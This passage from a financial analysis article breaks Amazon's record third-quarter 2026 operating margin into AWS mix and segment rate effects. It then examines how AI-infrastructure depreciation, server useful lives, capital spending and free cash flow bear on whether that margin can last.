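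| 0.6 / 0.9 / 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 / 0 / 0.3 | 1.48 | −0.12 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The top and bottom rows are limits, because all three segments had some severance costs. Assigning more of those costs to International would barely change the mix effect. AWS's larger share of sales therefore explains between two thirds and four fifths of the underlying increase, and better segment margins explain the rest.

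This reverses the result on reported figures. The special charges lowered margins in 2025 without changing sales, so nearly all of the 2.4 points they account for are in the rate effect. Excluding them reduces the rate effect from 2.87 points to about half a point and hardly changes the mix effect.

In the middle row, which seems the most plausible of the three, North America's margin is unchanged. The segment's operating income still grew by about $0.5 billion, in line with its sales. In that case, AWS produced almost all of the underlying increase, mostly because its sales grew.

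### Using the new margins as weights

The formula values the change in share at 2025 margins, but one could equally use those of 2026:

s₁r₁ − s₀r₀ = (s₁ − s₀)r₁ + s₀(r₁ − r₀)

On reported figures, the mix effect is then 1.43 points instead of 1.36, and the rate effect is 2.80 points instead of 2.87. The difference is small because only 0.07 points of the increase come from shares and margins changing together.

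Severance affects the 2025 margins but not the 2026 margins or any segment's share of sales. On the adjusted base, this version therefore gives a mix effect of 1.43 points, or 78% of the underlying increase, regardless of how Amazon divided the charge among its segments.

### Putting Prime Day back

Moving Prime Day out of the quarter also raised AWS's share of sales by reducing retail sales. Adding $7.2 billion back to the retail segments lowers AWS's share from 22.8% to 22.0%. Under the middle assumption about how severance was divided among the segments, this reduces the mix effect from 1.33 to 1.10 percentage points.

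If the moved sales had stayed in the quarter and earned a margin of 3% to 9%, as estimated earlier, the company's margin would also have been lower, at 13.5% to 13.7%. That is 1.5 to 1.7 points above the adjusted base, and the mix effect would still account for 66% to 75% of the increase. The calendar shift therefore exaggerates the effect of AWS's growth, which would have raised the margin anyway.

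### Other periods

One pair of quarters may be unrepresentative, so the next table repeats the calculation for longer periods. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported sales of $116.2 billion in North America and $42.2 billion in International, which leaves $42.2 billion for AWS. The rows marked "adjusted" exclude the special charges and, where they apply, the energy gain and tariff refunds of 2026. These adjustments are based on the assumption that $0.6 billion of the severance costs in the third quarter of 2025 belonged to AWS.

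| Comparison | Increase in margin (points) | Mix effect (points) | Rate effect (points) | Mix effect as a share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 to Q3 2026, adjusted | 1.84 | 1.33 | 0.51 | 72% |
| Q3 2024 to Q3 2026, as reported | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.15 | 61% |
| Q2 and Q3 combined, 2025 to 2026, adjusted | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 57% |
| Twelve months to September, 2025 to 2026, adjusted | 1.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 48% |

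A comparison with the third quarter of 2024 needs no assumption about severance. AWS's margin was already 38.1% then, so its rate effect over the two years is only 0.1 points. North America's rate effect is 1.0 points, because its margin rose from 5.9% to 7.7%. Much of the stores' improvement had happened by the third quarter of 2025.

Over twelve months, mix and rate contributed about equally. AWS's growth accelerated sharply during 2026, so its share of sales rose by only 2.6 percentage points in the twelve-month comparison, compared with 4.4 in the quarterly one. AWS's growth therefore explains most of the underlying increase for the record quarter, but not for the full twelve months.

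### The sources on one scale

The reported increase of 4.23 points can now be divided into parts that do not overlap. The ranges allow for every split of severance considered above and for a margin of 3% to 9% on the Prime Day sales.

| Source | Percentage points | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Special charges in the third quarter of 2025 | 2.4 | 56% |
| AWS growing faster than the retail segments, apart from Prime Day | 1.0 to 1.2 | 24% to 29% |
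| The move of Prime Day | 0.2 to 0.4 | 4% to 9% |
| Better segment margins, apart from all of the above | 0.2 to 0.7 | 6% to 15% |

The last row is the remainder, which covers everything else that changed: delivery costs, Amazon's own chips, advertising, depreciation, fuel, Leo and the job cuts. It is surprisingly small, since at $200,000 per job, the job cuts alone would have added 0.7 points, which equals or exceeds the top of the row's range.

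If Amazon kept savings of that size, other changes must have lowered segment margins by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Fuel and depreciation are obvious candidates. Amazon may instead have spent much of the money on new staff and higher pay, in which case the cuts raised the margin by less than estimated. The segment results are consistent with either explanation.

### Mix effects within the segments

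A segment's margin can rise because its sales shift toward higher-margin businesses. Advertising grew faster than the rest of the retail segments. If advertising had a 40% margin and everything else in retail earned about 2%, treating it as a separate segment would move about 0.16 percentage points from the rate effect to the mix effect, without changing the total.

Within AWS, the shift in sales mix probably lowered the margin instead. Jassy's figures imply that AI grew from at most 10% of AWS's sales in the second quarter of 2025 to about 15% a year later. If AI's margin was 20 points below the core business's, this shift took nearly a point off AWS's margin, or 0.2 points off the company's. In that case, the margin on AI or on the core business must have improved by more than AWS's rate effect suggests. Both calculations use assumed margins.

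### How Amazon assigns shared costs

The results also depend on how Amazon divides shared costs among its segments. Amazon says in its annual report that it allocates operating expenses by usage and records no revenue between segments. When the stores run their software on the company's servers, the retail segments bear part of the cost, but AWS records no revenue.

Suppose the stores used computing that cost $2 billion to provide in a quarter. If AWS charged them enough to earn its usual margin, the price would be about $3.3 billion, and $1.3 billion of operating income would move from the retail segments to AWS. Amazon's total operating income would not change. AWS's 38.6% margin and the retail segments' 6.6% margin therefore depend partly on an accounting policy.

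A constant policy matters less for changes than for levels, but Amazon notes that the retail segments' use of technology infrastructure varies with the season and peak periods. Moving Prime Day to the second quarter may have reduced the stores' share of server costs in the third quarter and increased AWS's. If so, the retail rate effects are slightly too high and AWS's is slightly too low.

Depreciation is another shared cost. AWS bore $21.5 billion of Amazon's $41.9 billion of depreciation and amortization on property and equipment in 2025, and the retail segments bore the rest. Each segment's rate effect shows only the net effect of depreciation and any savings that offset it. A flat margin could therefore mean that neither changed, or that a large increase in depreciation canceled a large gain in efficiency.

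### Why these shares are not causes

The mix effect holds margins fixed while shares change, but in practice one affects the other. If AWS had grown only as fast as the stores, more of its servers might have stood idle, and its margin might have been lower. In that case, some of AWS's rate effect would come from its growth. Growth could also have reduced the margin if AWS won customers by cutting prices or by selling AI services that earn less than the core business.

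A favorable mix effect can also result from weak retail growth, because AWS's share of sales depends on how fast retail sales grow as well as on how fast AWS does. If AWS's share had stayed at 18.3% and every segment had the margin it reported in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's margin would have been about 12.5%. The share could have stayed at that level in two ways. If AWS's sales had grown only 6%, as the retail segments' did, operating income would have been $23.8 billion. If retail sales had grown 39%, as AWS's did, operating income would have been $31.3 billion, which is $3.2 billion more than Amazon earned, though its margin would not have been a record.

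## Depreciation on AI equipment and whether the margin can last

Amazon spent $75.9 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the $34.2 billion of a year earlier. Most of it went to AWS and AI infrastructure, according to *AWS连续六季加速，亚马逊却遭抛售* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Very little of this reduced the quarter's operating income, because companies expense equipment gradually, through depreciation. Skeptics therefore argue that the margin is a record partly because Amazon has not yet recorded most of its AI spending as an expense.

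Amazon's balance sheet lists property and equipment at purchase cost minus the depreciation so far, which gives a rough measure of the depreciation still to be charged. This figure rose from $252.7 billion at the end of 2024 to $446.0 billion at the end of June 2026. The $193 billion increase was larger than the $131 billion of operating income Amazon earned in those eighteen months.

Much of the gap between Amazon's purchases of property and equipment and its depreciation comes from AWS. In 2025 AWS added $96.5 billion of property and equipment and recorded $21.5 billion of depreciation. That is about $4.50 of additions for every dollar of depreciation, up from $2 in 2023. A growing business normally buys more equipment than it wears out, so the gap does not prove that anything is wrong. But depreciation will keep rising for years even if Amazon stops increasing its spending.

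### From cash to cost

Depreciation begins only when an asset is ready for use. Amazon therefore records no depreciation on a data center during the roughly two years of work before the servers go in. For the servers, the delay is only a few months.

Once an asset is in use, Amazon records an equal part of its cost as depreciation in each quarter of its useful life. A $30,000 server with a five-year life adds $1,500 of depreciation a quarter. If customers still rent it in the sixth year, it brings in revenue with no depreciation. Jassy said in July that data centers last more than 30 years and that servers currently last at least five to six years, according to StatementDog.

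Amazon can also pay for equipment after it arrives. In the first half of 2026, the value of property that Amazon had received but not yet paid for rose by $20.6 billion, compared with $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025. Some of the servers in that total may have started to depreciate before Amazon counted them in capital expenditure, and part of the third quarter's $75.9 billion probably paid for them.

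Late payments would also explain why Amazon's plan implies spending 37% less in the fourth quarter than in the third. Amazon spent $172 billion in the first nine months and still expects to spend about $220 billion in all of 2026, which leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter. If the third quarter did not include unusually large payments for earlier deliveries, Amazon may exceed its plan.

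*Amazon Just Delivered a Record-Breaking Quarter* (Jadeja, 2026) gives third-quarter capital expenditure as $77.26 billion, about $1.4 billion more than Amazon's own figure of $75.9 billion. The difference is almost certainly money from property sales and incentives, which Amazon subtracts from its spending. In the second quarter, it bought $54.2 billion of property and equipment, received $1.1 billion from these sources and reported $53.1 billion.

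### What depreciation costs now

Depreciation is already rising faster than sales. The table shows depreciation and amortization from Amazon's cash flow statements next to capital expenditure. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 is an estimate based on the growth rates in the first two quarters, 33% and 31%.

| Quarter | Depreciation and amortization ($bn) | Share of sales | Capital expenditure ($bn) |
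|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 14.3 | 9.2% | 24.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 15.2 | 9.1% | 31.4 |
| Q3 2025 | 16.8 | 9.3% | 34.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 19.5 | 9.1% | 38.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 18.9 | 10.4% | 43.2 |
| Q2 2026 | 20.0 | 10.0% | 53.1 |
| Q3 2026 | about 22 | about 11% | 75.9 |

On this estimate, depreciation and amortization took about 1.6 percentage points more of sales in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If the share had stayed at the year-earlier 9.3%, the operating margin would have been about 15.5%. Skeptics tend to leave out that Amazon set its record despite this heavier charge. Part of the increase in the share came from moving Prime Day out of the quarter, which reduced sales but not depreciation.

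The line covers more than data centers. It also includes the cost of video and other content, leased assets and what Amazon calls "other". In 2025 the line totaled $65.8 billion, of which $41.9 billion, or 64%, was depreciation and amortization on property and equipment. That part grew 31% that year and the rest grew 15%, so property and equipment accounted for most of the increase.

Amazon publishes property depreciation by segment once a year.

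| | Depreciation, 2024 ($bn) | Depreciation, 2025 ($bn) | Share of segment sales, 2024 | Share of segment sales, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 14.3 | 15.5 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| International | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| AWS | 13.3 | 21.5 | 12.4% | 16.7% |
| Whole company | 32.1 | 41.9 | 5.0% | 5.8% |

AWS's depreciation rose 61% in 2025, three times as fast as its sales, which increased depreciation as a share of sales by 4.3 percentage points. AWS's operating margin fell by only 1.6 points, from 37.0% to 35.4%, because its other costs fell from 50.6% of sales to 47.9%. In the retail segments, depreciation hardly changed as a share of sales, despite the new robots and delivery stations.

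That year is the skeptics' best evidence so far, because depreciation grew faster than sales and AWS's margin fell. In 2026 AWS's sales growth roughly doubled and its margin recovered, even though Amazon's total depreciation was still growing by more than 30% a year. Depreciation reduces the margin when it grows faster than the revenue from the equipment.

### An illustration of the lag

Suppose that 60% of the $75.9 billion bought servers and other equipment with a five-year life, and 40% bought buildings with a thirty-year life. These proportions are assumptions. Once everything is in service, the quarterly cost is:

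Equipment: $45.5 billion ÷ 20 quarters = $2.28 billion

Buildings: $30.4 billion ÷ 120 quarters = $0.25 billion

Together, the new assets add $2.53 billion of depreciation a quarter, or 1.25% of the third quarter's sales. If they brought in no revenue and nothing else changed, Amazon's operating margin would fall from 13.9% to about 12.7%. If 80% of the money went into equipment instead of 60%, depreciation would be $3.2 billion a quarter, or 1.6 points of margin.

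Servers make up 90% of the quarterly cost in this example, and most of them start depreciating within months. The two-year wait for a new data center delays only the other 10%. So little of the spending has reached operating income mainly because Amazon spreads the cost of each server over five years. In the first full year of service, it would charge $10.1 billion of the $75.9 billion. After five years, it would have charged $50.6 billion and would then need new servers.

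A single quarter's spending is manageable for a company with $28.1 billion of operating income, but four such quarters in a row would add $10.1 billion of depreciation a quarter, equal to 5% of current sales. Amazon expects customers to pay for the capacity, so the effect on the margin depends on how much revenue comes in as depreciation rises.

### How long servers last

Management estimates the equipment's useful life, and a longer estimate raises current profit. Depreciation on a $30,000 server is $2,500 a quarter over three years, $1,500 over five and $1,250 over six. The total is the same in each case, so the estimate affects only the timing of the expense.

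Effective January 1, 2025, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of "a subset of our servers and networking equipment" from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI and machine learning. The change added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025 and reduced net income by $1.0 billion, mostly through AWS.

Without the change to a shorter useful life for equipment, AWS's margin for 2025 would have been as much as 1.1 points higher, and the whole company's 0.2 points higher. The change explains almost none of the increase in margin between the two third quarters, because Amazon used the shorter life in both.

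The $1.4 billion also gives an idea of how much equipment the change covered. Shortening a server's useful life from six years to five raises its yearly depreciation by a fifth if it is new, and by more if it is already in use. So depreciation on the affected equipment must have been at most about $7 billion a year before the change, around a third of AWS's total. Amazon may still depreciate many of its other servers over six years.

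Critics think even five years is too long a useful life for AI chips. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in late 2025 that cloud companies overstate their profits by assuming useful lives that are too long. Critics reason that each new generation of chips does more work for the same electricity, so customers will pay less for the old ones, until an old chip no longer earns enough to justify the power and space it uses.

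If Amazon depreciated a server over five years but retired it after three, it would still have 40% of the purchase price on its balance sheet and would have to charge that amount at once. This write-down would reduce operating income, but only some years after the five-year assumption had inflated profit. Readers who exclude write-downs as unusual items would never count that part of the cost.

Jassy said in July that servers and networking equipment take a little less than three years on average to break even, so their return depends heavily on the disputed question of how long they last. The table applies different equipment lives to the illustration above. The last column assumes the equipment breaks even after exactly three years and earns the same amount every year, and it excludes the cost of the building.

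| Life of the equipment | Quarterly depreciation, including buildings ($bn) | Share of Q3 2026 sales | Yearly return on the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.0 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 4 years | 3.1 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 6 years | 2.2 | 1.1% | 24% |

With a three-year life, the equipment would barely recover its cost and would contribute nothing toward the cost of the data center around it. The investment looks very good if the equipment lasts five years. Nearly all the profit on an AI server therefore comes after its third year, and critics doubt it will last beyond that point.

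Some evidence supports Amazon, including the five-year contracts for most of its AI capacity and the recent rise in rental prices for some older chips. Jassy said AWS has also found ways in the past to keep servers in use longer without worsening service for customers. But AI chips have been in heavy commercial use for only a few years, mostly during a shortage, when customers will rent even old equipment. Amazon has also shortened the useful lives of some equipment, for a reason similar to the one its critics give.

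A five-year contract also protects Amazon only if the customer can keep paying. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, reported that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages about $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's current annual sales. The commitment is part of at least $389.9 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on computing from several companies.

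Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, so it is financing one of the customers whose contracts support its assumptions. If an AI developer of this size could not pay, Amazon would still own the servers and have to keep depreciating them. It could rent them to someone else, but new customers would probably be hard to find during a crisis at a leading AI company.

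### Management's case for the spending

Jassy answers worries about spending by pointing to the shortage of capacity and to Amazon's projection that AWS will grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of such growth would nearly double AWS.

Amazon's construction plans are large enough for growth on that scale. According to StatementDog's summary of the July call, Amazon expects to have twice as much power capacity at the end of 2027 as in 2025. If AWS's sales grow 40% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2026 and 40% again in the next, they will also roughly double over that period, from $35.6 billion a quarter to about $70 billion. AWS could therefore meet the projection without earning much more from each unit of power than it did in 2025.

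Jassy also argues that a data center requires less investment after its first set of servers, because Amazon pays for the building once and can use it for five or six generations of equipment. This is a good argument about cash, but it matters less for the operating margin, because depreciation already spreads the building's cost over all those generations. The quarterly charge for the building will be the same with the second set of servers as with the first.

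The mix effect gives Amazon some protection. As AWS becomes a larger part of the company, AWS's margin can fall without lowering the company's overall margin. The next table shows an estimate of how much Amazon could spend in the year to the third quarter of 2027 before its overall margin dropped below 13.9%.

The estimate assumes that retail sales grow 10% at an unchanged margin, and that AWS's costs other than depreciation grow as fast as its sales. AWS's depreciation starts at its 2025 level of 16.7% of sales. The estimate also assumes that three quarters of capital expenditure goes to AWS, with the same asset lives as in the illustration.

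| AWS sales growth | Lowest AWS margin that keeps Amazon at 13.9% | Most Amazon could spend in the year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36.6% | 110 |
| 30% | 34.8% | 180 |
| 40% | 33.4% | 260 |

These limits are probably too low. By the same method, the $169.0 billion that Amazon spent in the year to June 2026 should have added $5.6 billion to its quarterly depreciation, but the whole depreciation and amortization line, including video and leases, rose by only $4.8 billion. Some older equipment had reached the end of its accounting life, and some new buildings were not yet in use. Raising the limits by about a fifth to allow for this gives roughly $130 billion, $215 billion and $310 billion.

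Amazon's capital spending was $210.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. If AWS grows 40%, that spending could rise by nearly half before depreciation lowered the company's margin. At 30% growth, any increase from the current level would lower the margin. At 20%, AWS's growth rate as recently as the third quarter of 2025, the current level of spending would lower the margin by about 0.8 percentage points.

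Amazon can therefore keep its record margin despite the coming depreciation if AWS grows about as fast as Jassy expects, but it has little slack. Even 30% growth, which would be excellent for a business with $184 billion of annual sales, would leave Amazon no room to spend more.

### What could upset the calculation

Management expects capital expenditure to increase markedly in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻, but has not given a figure. If AWS grows 40%, it could support a 30% increase from the planned $220 billion, to $286 billion. A 50% increase, to $330 billion, would be more than that growth could support, on the estimate above.

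Higher memory prices make the problem worse because they raise spending without adding capacity. If all of the roughly $20 billion they added to Amazon's 2026 plan goes into equipment with a five-year life, depreciation will rise by $1 billion a quarter, or half a percent of third-quarter sales.

The depreciation will also outlast the memory shortage. If memory prices fell in 2027, new servers would cost less, but Amazon would keep depreciating the servers it bought at high 2026 prices until about 2031. A competitor that bought its servers later could then charge customers less and still make a profit.

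The margin could also fall if AI computing stops being scarce. Management said in October that AI margins were improving despite heavy depreciation and that AWS's long-term returns do not depend on a shortage, but Amazon has earned those margins during a shortage. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect more than $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, Herrera reported, and much of the capacity it pays for will compete for the same customers.

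If supply caught up with demand, prices for short-term capacity would probably fall first, while customers on long contracts would keep paying the agreed price until renewal. Depreciation would not fall with prices, so nearly all of any price cut would come out of operating income. In July, Amazon put its AI sales at $25 billion a year. A 10% price cut across those sales would cost about $0.6 billion a quarter, or 0.3 points of margin. The same cut would cost four times as much if AI sales reached $100 billion.

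Amazon could respond by buying fewer servers. Jassy said in July that "if the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital." This would limit the damage to the margin, because servers account for most of the depreciation and Amazon orders them late. It would not help with servers already in place, which would have up to five years of depreciation left, or with half-finished data centers.

### The fourth-quarter forecast

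Amazon's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 implies a lower operating margin, 12.7% at the midpoints of its ranges for operating income and sales. The margin would be 11.9% at the bottom of both ranges ($28.5 billion ÷ $240 billion) and 13.6% at the top of both ($33.5 billion ÷ $247 billion). A new record is barely possible within the forecast, since the highest income on the lowest sales would give just under 14.0%.

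The holiday season explains more than half of the expected drop. Shoppers buy far more in the last three months of the year, so low-margin retail sales become a larger part of the total. If AWS's sales grow 40% from the fourth quarter of 2025, they will reach about $50 billion, or 20.5% of the midpoint of the sales forecast, down from 22.8% of sales in the third quarter. If each segment's margin stayed the same, that shift would lower the company's margin from 13.9% to about 13.2%.

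For the margin to fall from 13.2% to the midpoint of 12.7%, the segments themselves would have to earn about $1 billion less in total. The stores usually do better in the holiday quarter because warehouses and delivery vans are fuller. If the retail segments repeated their 7.0% margin from the fourth quarter of 2025, AWS's margin would have to fall to about 35%, 3.6 points lower than in the third quarter, to produce the midpoint. New depreciation could account for a drop of that size.

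The forecast may also be cautious, as it was in the previous two quarters. If Amazon beat the top of this forecast by $1.6 billion, as it did in the third quarter, and had sales of $247 billion, its operating margin would be 14.2%, another record.

Comparing the forecast with the previous holiday quarter avoids the seasonal problem. Amazon reported a margin of 11.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, so the midpoint of the forecast would be a gain of one point. But without special charges, the margin in that quarter was 12.8%. By that measure, the margin would not have improved in a year, even though AWS would have grown from about 17% of sales to more than 20%.

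### Free cash flow

Free cash flow deducts capital expenditure in full when Amazon pays it, without the delay that depreciation introduces. In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash, 29% more than in the year before. Capital expenditure was $210.7 billion, so free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion, compared with positive $14.8 billion a year earlier.

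Most of the yearly outflow of about $42.4 billion came in the record quarter. Amazon's operations brought in about $42.4 billion in those three months (the match is a coincidence), and capital expenditure was $75.9 billion. Free cash flow was therefore about −$33.5 billion, while operating income was $28.1 billion.

Neither free cash flow nor operating income alone gives a fair account of the quarter. Free cash flow counts the full cost of a data center when Amazon pays for it, even though the building will last 30 years. Operating income includes only the quarter's share of that cost, but that share is correct only if the assumed lives are. Jassy accepts that building so many data centers at once will hold back free cash flow. He expects it to recover once AWS's revenue grows faster than its spending, but doesn't say when that will happen.

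Amazon has been borrowing to cover the difference and to pay for investments in other companies. Its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $128.9 billion in June 2026, when it also held $123 billion of cash and marketable securities. Interest expense was $1.3 billion in the second quarter, up from $0.5 billion a year earlier, an increase equal to 0.4% of that quarter's sales. Operating income excludes interest, so the record margin leaves out this part of the cost of the AI build-out.

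### The share price

Amazon's shares fell 6.7% after the results, from $243.79 at the close on October 29 to $227.40 in premarket trading the next day, Jadeja reported. The drop took about $177 billion off the company's market value. D'Innocenzio attributed the selling to worries about the core business and about how much cash Amazon was using for AI.

Other disappointments make it hard to say how much of the drop came from the spending. 金融界 reported that sales of $201.9 billion were slightly below the $202.2 billion analysts expected, and that earnings per share were $1.89, below the expected $1.97. Advertising growth was also weaker than expected, and the forecast for fourth-quarter operating income was below analysts' estimates. Alphabet's shares had already plunged that Thursday after it reported its own heavy spending and slower growth, so investors were nervous about the whole industry.

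Amazon had already announced the planned $220 billion in spending in July. In October, investors learned that the yearly cash outflow had grown from $7.6 billion to $42.4 billion in one quarter, and that spending would rise again in 2027. Analysts who cover the company were calmer. Jadeja counted 59 recommendations to buy the shares and none to sell.
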